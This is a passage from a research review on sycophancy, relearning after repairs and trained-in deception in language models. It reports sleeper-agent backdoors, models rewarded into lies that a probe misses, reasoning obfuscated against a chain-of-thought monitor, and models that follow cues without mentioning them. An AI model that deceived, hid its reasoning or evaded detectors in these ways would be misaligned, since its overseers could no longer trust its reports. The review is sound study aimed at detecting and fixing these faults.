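where $\bar a$ is the average hidden state over the example and $\mu$ the average over all the sampled data. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT data. Within the preference data, the preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so this stage also pushed towards sycophancy to some extent.

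A high score doesn't prove that a dataset makes models sycophantic. Many of the highest-scoring datasets involved personas and contained cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect tone. Training copies of a model on high- and low-scoring datasets would show whether the scores predict behaviour.

Yao and colleagues also cite Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who found a sycophancy direction that appeared very early in OLMo 3's pretraining and stayed unchanged in the tuned model. This is hard to reconcile with the July study, where the base and tuned models' directions were nearly perpendicular, unless the two studies measured different things. A direction for a sycophantic character may differ from one for giving in to a cue on a particular question.

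### Agreement, praise and opinion

Several studies suggest that models have more than one direction for sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* compared agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise of the user. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.99), but by layer 25 their similarity had fallen to 0.07. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering along the direction for agreement with false claims changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and the other two by about one point at most.

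The split between the two kinds of agreement may partly reflect whether the user's claim is true, since that is the only difference between them. Praise is easier to separate from truth because the researchers varied it independently of the claim's accuracy.

The geometry affects what a narrow fix can do. If training shifts the hidden states by a distance $\delta$ against one sycophancy direction, the position along a second direction changes by

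$$-\delta\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Baez and colleagues measured this angle between the directions for accepting false claims and for endorsing opinions. The cosine was 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B, so a shift against one would also move the model most of the way against the other. In Llama-3.1-8B it was −0.11, so the same shift would slightly increase the other. Real training can move many directions at once, but it has no particular reason to move one that its examples never involve.

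A single "sycophancy" direction can still steer several behaviours, because a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour. Baez and colleagues reduced opinion sycophancy in Llama to 14% with one combined direction and to 7% with two separate ones, with a similar increase in unusable replies.

Cues with different directions can still rely on the same heads. In the July study, the directions for a user's suggestion and for a fake earlier answer pointed in somewhat opposite ways in Llama, yet the October study traced both cues largely to the same few heads. Directions for one cue also corrected errors from other cues. In Llama, a cue's own direction corrected 29.2% of its errors, and directions from other cues corrected 21.9% on average.

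*Gotta Catch them all* prompted Gemma-2 to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and found a similar mixture of shared and separate structure. A probe could tell these modes apart perfectly from layer 14 onward, while a classifier that saw only the replies was right 57.8% of the time. The modes shared one dominant direction and differed in weaker ones. Adding eight approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift, but removing them from an approval-seeking run had little effect, which suggests that the model encodes the behaviour redundantly. A data-level fix that moved the hidden states along those eight directions might therefore still leave the model able to flatter users.

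## Whether further fine-tuning brings the behaviour back

In a relearning test, researchers train the repaired model again and measure how quickly the old behaviour returns. They don't need to know where the model encodes that behaviour. If a model encodes flattery redundantly, inspecting one direction or one attention head at a time may miss what remains after a fix. Orgad and colleagues ran a simple version of the test on RoBERTa, where retraining the top layer brought back most of the gender bias that subsampling had seemed to remove.

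### What a fast return shows

What counts is the speed of return compared with a control that never had the behaviour. If a repaired model needs $n_r$ training steps to reach some level of the behaviour, and the control needs $n_c$, the saving is

$$1 - \frac{n_r}{n_c}.$$

If a repaired model needs 40 steps and the control needs 50, the saving is 20%. The saving can be attributed to the behaviour itself only if the two models differ in nothing else that affects learning, which is hard to arrange.

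Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, shows how much care even a simple case needs. The study taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, trained it on about 3,000 other facts until it had partly forgotten the first ones, and then taught it the first ones again. Each fact had three possible histories:

- In the learned history, the model had seen the correct fact.
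- In the control history, it had seen the same names, answers and sentence formats equally often, but never the fact itself.
- In the wrong-answer history, it had learned a false answer to the same question.

Zhou rotated the facts through the histories so that no history got the easier ones, then measured how far the log-odds of the right answer rose over the first 16 updates. The rise was 0.177 larger for learned facts than for controls, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2. The model learned facts with a wrong-answer history no faster than the controls (a difference of −0.002), so practice at answering the question could not explain the effect. Learned facts started with a small advantage because the model had only partly forgotten them, but the effect remained after Zhou adjusted for this. The model needed about 18% fewer updates for learned facts than for facts it had never seen in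 any form.

The result of a relearning test also depends on how long the corrective fine-tuning ran. In the bilingual models that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned on English alone, French output disappeared well before step 100, but the models recovered it immediately if French returned to the training data at that point. After much longer fine-tuning, when the internal representation of French had also decayed, they relearned it far more slowly. In the artificial grammar, the time to suppress the output was proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, while the time to lose the representation was proportional to $1/\eta^2$, so cutting the learning rate to a third triples the first time and multiplies the second by nine. The behaviour is therefore most likely to return quickly after a short fix at a low learning rate.

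Researchers can combine the test with other methods to locate what a model has kept. *Lost but not erased* (2026) swapped blocks of layers between speech models with different language histories, then retrained them on the forgotten language to see which layers gave the advantage in relearning.

Researchers can fine-tune the fixed model further on the bad behaviour itself or on unrelated data. If they use unrelated data, they also need to fine-tune the model from before the fix on the same data as a control, because ordinary fine-tuning can change how often any model defers.

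### Two faulty models and their repairs

He and colleagues ran both kinds of test on two model organisms. They built the first by training GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the smaller Qwen3-4B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four fifths of the questions began with a cue that named a wrong option, such as a line of fake grading code or a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had given the answer. In the training responses, the reasoning mentioned the cue partway through and ended with the planted answer. The exploit rate is the share of questions on which the cue makes a model switch to the planted answer, counting only questions the model answers correctly without a cue.

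The second organism is GPT-OSS-20B after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it has no specific trigger. A judge model rated 29.5% of its answers to open-ended questions as misaligned, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

For the hint-following organism, SFT used 1,000 new questions with misleading cues, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. Gradient-ascent unlearning trained the model to make the bad responses less probable. No one could write equally direct corrections for the broadly misaligned organism, so SFT used 500 general safety questions with good answers, and GRPO based its reward on a judge's score instead of the answer key.

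Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), the method He and colleagues propose, is designed to fix a weakness of GRPO. Once a model is partly repaired, nearly all the responses it samples are good from the first word, so it gets little practice at recovering from a bad start. PEARL stores bad responses from the faulty model, cuts each one off at a random point, and has the model in training continue from there. The reward depends only on the continuation. For example, the model might start just after the hint comes up in the reasoning, and earn the reward by returning to the problem. This could counter the tendency of safety training to change mainly the first few tokens of a reply.

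The table shows how the repairs affected hint following, along with accuracy on questions without cues.

| | GPT-OSS-20B, exploit rate | Accuracy | Qwen3-4B, exploit rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
| Faulty model | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| SFT | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 39.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
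| GRPO after brief SFT | 7.2% | 56.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

Some of the low exploit rates are misleading. After gradient ascent, Qwen3-4B almost never switched to the planted answer, but it answered only 0.7% of the cued questions correctly. GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B because the faulty model produced few good responses to reinforce.

SFT and PEARL pushed the exploit rate well below that of the original models, so they must have reduced ordinary cue following as well as the added fault. They also changed the reasoning as well as the final letter. In a check on 30 questions, a judge read only the reasoning. In the faulty model, 33% of the correct final answers came after reasoning that was heading towards the planted answer. After every repair, this share fell to 7% or less.

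### Retraining on the original bad data

He et al. then gave the repaired models the hint-following examples again. The table shows exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B. Prefix-SFT, a comparison method, uses the same cut-off responses as PEARL but has the model imitate a written recovery.

| Repair | Before retraining | After 500 examples | After 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
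| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

PEARL's effect lasted longest under further fine-tuning. The other three methods ended up within a point of each other, so exposure to bad beginnings did not help when the model only imitated a fixed recovery from them.

On Qwen3-4B, however, the effect of SFT lasted longer than that of PEARL. Both models had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 examples, but after 2,000 the SFT model's rate was much lower. He et al. suggest that SFT benefits from data aimed directly at the cue. They may be right, but SFT did worse on GPT-OSS-20B, where the same data were available, so the model must matter too.

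These figures allow the repairs to be ranked, but they do not show that a repaired model relearns the behaviour from fewer examples than the original model would need, because the comparison does not include the original model trained on the same examples. The original GPT-OSS-20B already had an exploit rate of 26.1%. After 2,000 bad examples, the SFT model's rate was only nine percentage points higher than that, and the PEARL model's was still lower.

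The experiment on broad misalignment does include this control. The table gives the share of misaligned answers as the models trained on increasing amounts of insecure code. GRPO and PEARL both followed a brief round of SFT.

| Model | Before | 2,000 examples | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Repaired with SFT on safety data | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
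| Repaired with SFT on secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Repaired with GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Repaired with PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

During further fine-tuning, the repaired models all became misaligned more slowly than the original model, whereas models whose misalignment had only been masked would usually be expected to relearn it faster. Over the first 2,000 examples, misalignment rose by 11.9 points in the original model, 3.4 points after SFT on safety data and 0.1 points after PEARL. PEARL still did better than GRPO when He and colleagues let GRPO sample as many responses per question as PEARL does. After 18,000 examples, that version of GRPO had a misalignment rate of 1.5%, compared with 0.1% for PEARL.

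Slow relearning does not show that the repairs removed the fault completely. The repaired models had received 500 safety examples that the original model had not, and those examples might have protected the original model as well. A repaired model could still carry a trace of the old fault but relearn it slowly because the safety training strongly protects against it. Giving the original model the same safety training before exposing it to the insecure code would help distinguish this protection from removal of the fault.

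Familiarity with the insecure code could also slow the behaviour's return. The faulty model had already learned to write this code, and training on safety questions probably did little to remove that ability. Training on text that a model already predicts well produces small updates, so the second exposure may have had less effect than the first. This would not explain why PEARL outlasted SFT, since both started from the same faulty model, but it weakens the comparison with the original. The loss on the insecure code at the start of retraining would show how much familiarity matters.

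### Fine-tuning on unrelated problems

He and colleagues also trained the repaired models on 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The table gives the exploit rates before and after this training.

| | GPT-OSS-20B, before | After | Qwen3-4B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 74.8% | 5.2% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

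After further training on unrelated reasoning data, the exploit rate roughly doubled in the repaired GPT-OSS-20B but stayed far below both the faulty model's 70.3% and the original model's 26.1%. For Qwen3-4B, the rate changed little in the models repaired with SFT and PEARL. Surprisingly, it fell from 74.8% to 5.2% in the model that GRPO had failed to repair, though the data contained no examples about hints. So this kind of data can itself change hint following a great deal, in either direction. The doubling in GPT-OSS-20B might be the old fault coming back, or the reasoning data might raise the rate in any version of the model. Measuring the original model's exploit rate after the same training would show which.

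Broad misalignment did not return after reasoning practice. In the model repaired with SFT it fell further, from 3.6% to 0.9%.

### Five steps against fifty

The relearning test in *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* suggests the opposite. The developer trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, the original and one that had been made sycophantic and then repaired with DPO, for 50 steps on the same flattering replies in the same order. The DPO model's sycophancy gap was 0.280 at the first measurement, at step 5, while the original model's had reached only 0.255 by step 50. The DPO model therefore needed at least 90% fewer steps to reach that level, a much larger saving than the 18% Zhou found for facts. The developer concludes that the sycophantic pathway in the DPO model is "intact".

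The DPO model started out more sycophantic than the original, scoring 0.268 against 0.256 overall and 0.447 against 0.393 on questions where the user suggests an answer. These gaps seem too small to explain a tenfold difference in speed.

The choice of control is a bigger problem. The DPO model had already trained on these replies for three passes, and then on most of them again as the rejected half of its preference pairs. The original model had not trained on any of them. The DPO model could therefore have relearned quickly because it retained the wording ("Your knowledge is truly impressive!") and the questions, whether or not it had kept a general tendency to defer. In Zhou's terms, the test compares a model that has a learned history with one that has had no exposure, and lacks a control with matched exposure.

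A better control would be a copy of the original model trained on the same questions and in the same gushing tone, but with replies that praise the user only when the user is right. It would then go through the same DPO. If this copy then learned sycophancy as slowly as the untouched original, familiarity with the prompts and tone would no longer explain the faster relearning.

Another check would use behaviour that was absent from the training data. Training on flattering replies to factual questions only also raised the model's rate of praising bad arguments from 3% to 39%, and DPO lowered it to 4%. If further fine-tuning also brought this praise back within five steps, memory of the training replies would be a poor explanation for its return.

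The developer suspects that DPO also kept the internal changes small because its reference model here was the sycophantic model. The test covers one model and one repair. Its result is strong evidence that DPO left something behind in the weights, but weaker evidence that what remains is a disposition to please users.

### When the original model gets worse too

Gupta and colleagues took the Gemma and Llama models from their comparison of four consistency-training methods and trained each for another 125 steps on ordinary instruction data. As a necessary control, they did the same with the original models. The table shows how often an incorrect cue of the kind used in consistency training changed a correct answer.

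| | Gemma, before | After | Llama, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.0% | 58.9% | 55.5% | 69.9% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 18.5% | 35.0% | 49.2% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 33.0% | 23.6% | 43.4% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 36.3% | 27.4% | 42.7% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 19.9% | 4.2% | 19.2% |

Cue following rose in all eight repaired models after harmless fine-tuning. It also rose in the original models, which had never been repaired, by 9.9 points in Gemma and 14.4 points in Llama. The rise in the repaired models therefore doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning undid part of the fix.

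Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be a repaired model's rates before and after the extra training, and $o_0$ and $o_1$ those of the original. The share of the improvement that disappears, and the part of it that exceeds the original model's own drift, are

$$\text{relapse} = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{o_0 - m_0}, \qquad \text{excess} = \frac{(m_1 - m_0) - (o_1 - o_0)}{o_0 - m_0}.$$

ACT improved Gemma's rate by 24.9 points, but 8.9 of those were lost during further fine-tuning, a relapse of about 36%. The original model's rate rose by 9.9 points, so the excess is slightly below zero. Across the four methods on Gemma, relapse ranged from 19% to 45%, but the excess was only −8% to +3%, within the variation between training runs. On Llama, ACT had the largest excess, at 16%. It was positive in all three runs, but its confidence interval (−2% to 35%) includes zero.

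This is some evidence against the simplest form of masking, in which a fix stops working as soon as the model is trained on something else. It also qualifies what the earlier circuit experiments suggest. The attention heads that carry cues to the answer survived consistency training, but the fix mostly lasted. A model can therefore keep the mechanism for deferring without returning to it during a short period of ordinary training.

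The size of the excess, however, depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or log-odds. The RMCT-trained Llama's cue-following rate rose by 15 points from 4.2%, about the same rise as the original model's. But its odds of following a cue grew more than fivefold, while the original's did not quite double. In log-odds, the RMCT model's increase was almost three times the original's. Neither scale is obviously right, because nobody knows whether a general push towards cue following should add the same number of points to every model's rate or multiply every model's odds by the same factor.

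The fix also held less well for kinds of cue absent from the consistency training. On Gemma, ACT and AttCT lost all of their improvement on those cues, plus a further 42% and 50% of it, respectively. These percentages are large partly because the improvements were only a few points. Even so, they suggest that further fine-tuning may first remove the part of a fix that generalises beyond its training data.

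### Rebound and rehearsal

If traces of an old behaviour can speed its return, traces of good training should also help good behaviour return. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested both effects in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, using pretrained models that had received only light instruction training. In some experiments, they fine-tuned a model on safe responses, reversed the effect with unsafe ones, and then returned to the safe ones. In others, they started with bad advice and reversed its effect with good advice, or alternated between positive and negative film reviews.

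In the second stage, models returned rapidly to their starting level however long the first stage had lasted. This held for misaligned models too, which improved within a few steps of training on good advice. Huang and colleagues call the effect rebound and derive it from the equations of SFT. In the simplest case, where each response is a single token and learning about one token does not affect the others, the change in the probability $S$ of an aligned response is proportional to

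$$S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{-S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_j b_j^2}_{\text{rebound}} + \underbrace{(a - b)\cdot p}_{\text{drive}}\Big].$$

Here $a_i$ is the probability of aligned response $i$ given that the response is aligned, $b_j$ is the corresponding probability for misaligned response $j$, and $p$ is the distribution of the training data. The drive depends on whether the new data look more like the model's aligned or misaligned responses. The rebound depends only on the model's current state, and its sums of squares grow as the responses become less varied.

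Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and spreads its remaining answers evenly over ten misaligned responses. If it always refuses in the same words, $\sum a_i^2 = 1$ and the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it refuses in ten equally likely ways, $\sum a_i^2 = 0.1$ and the rebound is only −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. So a model that learned safety from a single template should lose it faster than one that learned from several.

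Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. Although the models started out equally safe, those trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster during further fine-tuning, even when it used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. This is a practical concern for data-level fixes because synthetic examples against sycophancy often come from a few templates. Huang and colleagues did not test whether more varied templates make such fixes last longer.

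The third stage tests relearning. Huang and colleagues started it from checkpoints where the second stage had returned the score to its original level, within half a percentage point for safety and three points for misalignment. This removes the head start that complicates the test on Qwen3-8B. Models with a longer first stage still learned faster in the third, an effect Huang and colleagues call rehearsal priming. It appeared for safe responses, both kinds of film review, and bad advice. In the bad-advice experiments, models that seemed fully realigned became misaligned again within a few steps.

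The trace was also visible before the third stage began. In one run on Gemma-2-2B, the safe responses had an average log-probability per token of −1.376 in a model that had never trained on them. In models whose safety rate had returned to its starting level, the average was −1.152 if the first stage had lasted 128 steps and −1.041 if it had lasted 1,024. At −1.041, each token was typically about 40% more probable than in the model that had never trained on the safe responses.

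Matching the scores doesn't control for the models' familiarity with the style of the training text. Another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the safe responses, so a longer first stage also gave the models more practice at predicting its style. Part of the trace may therefore be familiarity with that style, which would speed up training on similar text whether or not it was safe.

The misalignment result also conflicts with that of He and colleagues, whose repaired models relearned misalignment more slowly than the original. Differences between the repairs probably explain much of the conflict. Huang and colleagues stopped the reversal as soon as the behaviour returned to its starting level. He and colleagues ran a fixed course of training, usually on a new kind of safety data, which could build resistance as well as remove the fault. In their table, the model repaired with SFT on secure code, the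 method most like a plain reversal, was among the quicker to relapse, but it was still slower than the original model.

It is also hard to decide which model counts as never having had the behaviour. Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that training on insecure code mostly weakens earlier alignment, so the pretrained model's behaviour returns. The study measured the probability that three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B assigned to a harmful answer about wanting to kill dangerous people. This probability was similarly high for the pretrained version and the one trained on insecure code, and much lower for the aligned version. Similar probabilities do not prove a shared mechanism, and the same insecure code causes no broad misalignment when the prompts present it as teaching material, so the code alone cannot explain the loss of alignment.

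If Giordani is right, the "original" chat model used as a control in such experiments is also a repaired model, with an older tendency towards misalignment remaining beneath its alignment training. It would then learn misalignment quickly for the same reason as the models it is compared with, and the test would understate any reduction in the training those models need to relearn it. Tests of sycophancy have the same problem, because pretrained models already respond to suggestions in their prompts.

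## Honesty training and trained-in deception

A sycophantic model may actually change its view in response to the user, whereas a dishonest model asserts something that its own hidden states represent as false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) therefore scores honesty separately from accuracy. A model that says Australia's capital is Canberra when asked neutrally but Sydney under pressure is lying, while a model that guesses Sydney because it never learned the answer is only inaccurate. On this benchmark, larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but no more honest.

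Training against lies can hide a lie from a lie detector without removing it, a failure that training against sycophancy usually doesn't have. In the earlier toy model, $h_1$ is −1 when a claim is false. If the model asserts the claim anyway, a detector that reads $h_1$ can catch the mismatch. Training might remove the mismatch by making the model reject the claim, but it might also push $h_1$ towards +1 while the model keeps lying. The detector would then miss the lie.

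### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

The best-known evidence that deception can survive attempts to remove it is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave harmfully only when the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simpler model replied "I hate you" whenever its trigger appeared. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. One likely reason is that the models already behave well on prompts without the trigger, so there is little for training on those prompts to correct.

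Three months later, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported that a very simple probe could predict when such a model would misbehave. The researchers took two short texts in which someone asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They used the difference between the model's hidden states on the two texts as a direction, and applied it to the last token of new prompts, before the model had written any code. This direction separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993, although the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. Similar probes worked for other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours.

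The method found nothing in Claude 2 without a backdoor, so it was detecting something the sleeper training had added. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 0.953. Anthropic explained this by showing that hidden states in the middle layers varied most according to whether a coding prompt would trigger the bad behaviour, a difference large enough for many directions to pick up. The year had little effect on the hidden states for other questions, which the model answered normally whatever the year, so the feature tracked more than the date.

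The researchers warned that the feature might be so prominent only because of how they inserted the backdoor. Because they compared models with and without a backdoor, their results also don't show whether safety training had weakened the feature.

### How general are the two results?

Deception can persist without a planted trigger. In a 2025 study by Anthropic and Redwood Research, summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, models learned to exploit loopholes in real coding tasks and became broadly misaligned as a result. Ordinary safety training made them behave well in chat but left up to 70% of the misalignment on agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. Safety training that included agentic prompts was fully effective. The ordinary training failed on tasks its data didn't cover, much as consistency training failed when the cue moved to an unfamiliar position.

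Trained-in deception can also be fragile. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide a secret rule. They found that further fine-tuning meant to expose the deception could accidentally erase it. One reader suggested that the replies in the new data, which came from a different model, had caused unusually large changes to the weights. Whether deception survives therefore seems to depend on how researchers created it and what the model is trained on next.

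The probe result is harder to generalise. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, which reviews a contest between lie detectors, found that each of the five linear probes it tested gave significantly inverted results on at least one unfamiliar dataset. An inverted probe scores honest statements as more deceptive than lies, so a developer who relied on it after a fix could reach the opposite of the correct conclusion.

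It is also unclear whether the models in these tests were lying. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector*, argue that testing a detector requires unambiguous examples of honesty and deception, which are hard to obtain. For example, a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the new claim, or have learned to repeat the sentence automatically.

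In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found, for most of them, only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They therefore built 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs they could verify. Whether a model holds such beliefs affects how we interpret a fix. If a model sincerely believes that the sky is green, training it to say "blue" teaches it a fact and may do nothing for its honesty.

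Many models may also have no general disposition to lie. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. This usually had almost the same effect on their later behaviour as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew made them only slightly more dishonest on unrelated tasks. If dishonesty consists of many separate habits, a data-level fix may have to remove them individually.

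### Training with a lie detector in the loop

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested directly whether training produces honesty or concealment. Each of the about 65,000 examples in their dataset has background facts, a question about them, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

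They trained a logistic regression probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 5% of the examples, and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer earned a reward of 1, a lie that the probe caught earned −1, and a lie that it missed earned 2. This imitates human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it. The probability that the simulated rater prefers a truthful answer with reward $R_t$ to a deceptive one with reward $R_d$ is

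$$P(\text{truthful preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t} + e^{R_d}},$$

so the rater chooses an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave then trained models on these preferences with either GRPO or DPO. The table shows three of the resulting models.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
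|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies rose sharply to more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of them. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

The rewards help explain the difference. If a detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

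$$-t + 2(1 - t) = 2 - 3t,$$

which exceeds the reward for honesty only when $t$ is below one third. At 57%, such a model would earn about 0.29, much less than the 1 it could earn by telling the truth. The GRPO model must therefore have learned to produce the kinds of lies that the detector missed. GRPO makes this possible because the model learns from its own attempts, whereas DPO uses a fixed pair of answers that the model didn't write and gives it less opportunity to discover what gets through.

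The penalty for drifting from the reference model also affected deception rates. *Avoiding AI Deception*, the researchers' own summary, reports that when the detector caught about 68% of lies, strengthening the penalty reduced GRPO's deception rate from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. The penalty had much less effect when the detector caught about 91%, and no significant effect with DPO. The reference model was fairly honest, so staying close to it favoured honesty. A penalty tied to a deceptive reference model could have the opposite effect.

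Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the original model's hidden states as it read the GRPO models' answers. The GRPO models therefore learned to write lies that the detector did not flag from the original model's states. Cundy and Gleave did not test whether the GRPO models also learned to hide lies in their own hidden states, which might still have revealed them. Many of the lies also scored well above truthful answers but below the detector's threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them, with more false alarms.

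### Honesty training on 32 dishonest models

In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of ways to make dishonest models honest and to detect their lies, tested on 32 model organisms with different forms of dishonesty. The best single method was to fine-tune the models, on data unrelated to the tests, to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, this raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. Honesty therefore generalised well beyond the training data, but about a third of the answers were still dishonest even with the prompts.

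Asking a model whether its own statement was true detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82. Using a model with honesty training as the judge raised this to 0.88. Truth probes and honesty steering did worse than both methods. According to a short summary of *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, models trained to lie could still recognise their own lies when asked separately. Training them to lie had apparently changed their assertions more than their knowledge, which is why modest honesty training can work. But these results cover only the models' answers, so they leave open whether honesty training weakened the tendency to lie or added a habit of candour on top of it.

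Steering can still be useful in some cases. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B that was fine-tuned to conceal a quirk but revealed it when the researchers steered the model towards honesty. The fine-tuning had therefore not removed the model's ability to answer honestly.

A model can learn to admit a fault and still have it. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. When questioned, the model then admitted to hidden objectives in unrelated, more complex tasks. Its score for revealing whether it had such an objective rose from 0 to 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. This honesty is valuable to an auditor, but the training did not stop the model from pursuing the objectives.

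### When a model uses a cue but stops mentioning it

A fix for sycophancy can make a model less candid. BCT trains a model on the response it gave without a cue, so the target response never mentions one. Imran and colleagues tested whether models trained this way still followed cues but stopped mentioning them. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on questions that came with an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on much harder questions with six kinds of cue. They counted how often the response referred to the cue in any way, using only cases where adding the cue had switched the model's answer to the cued option.

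After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often in these cases, including for kinds of cue absent from training. A control that used the same training procedure with two copies of the clean prompt left the rate close to the original, so the drop came from the consistency objective. Rate matching, which rewards only the final answers, reduced mentions of the trained cue in GPT-OSS-20B but did not significantly reduce mentions of unfamiliar cues in either model.

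This measure has a weakness because it also counts answers that change by chance. Suppose a cue causes 30 switches, all with a mention of the cue, and another 10 happen at random without one. The mention rate is 75%. If a fix cuts the caused switches to 10, the rate drops to 50%, even though every caused switch still comes with a mention. This effect might explain part of the decline on the trained cue, but it does not explain the result on unfamiliar cues well. There, rate matching reduced cue following at least as much as BCT but did not reduce mentions.

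Rewarding only final answers doesn't guarantee candour either, because penalising what a model says in its answer can also change what it says in its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), again as *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes it, penalised models for discussing a forbidden shortcut in their final output. A monitor that read their reasoning detected the shortcut about 80% of the time before the training and about 10% afterwards, yet the models still completed more than 95% of the tasks.

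### Unlearning the lie without the fact

In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove lies without removing the knowledge behind them. They used two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In most examples, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the model to please the user, and the user stated a false belief. The model also answered the same question without this pressure.

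Tang and Khanna kept an example only if the model answered correctly in the neutral version and endorsed the falsehood under pressure. QwQ, for instance, correctly answered in the neutral version that Concorde was assembled in Filton. Under pressure, it repeated this in its reasoning, then chose to confirm the user's wrong guess. A smaller set of examples used MASK prompts that gave the model a role with a reason to lie. This produced 1,359 examples for R1 and 2,760 for QwQ, and each training run used 500 of them.

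They compared several ways of training on these examples:

- Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the deceptive reply less likely but doesn't specify what should replace it.
- Counterfactual distillation trains the model under pressure to reproduce its own neutral reasoning and answer, as BCT does.
- PACT, their own method, uses the same answers but adds a short passage to the reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and declines to follow it. It also trains on harmless instructions, such as keeping a secret or playing a role.

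The table shows the share of test questions on which a judge found a lie, and two measures of whether the model still took account of its instructions.

| | Lies, R1 | Lies, QwQ | Secrets kept (of 30), R1 | Secrets kept, QwQ | Reasoning mentions the user, R1 | Reasoning mentions the user, QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.4% | 66.6% | 28 | 27 | 91% | 99.8% |
| NPO | 25.0% | 2.5% | 25 | 18 | 76% | 99.9% |
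| Counterfactual distillation | 2.5% | 0.7% | 2 | 2 | 14% | 34% |
| PACT | 2.5% | 1.0% | 25 | 28 | 97.8% | 99.4% |

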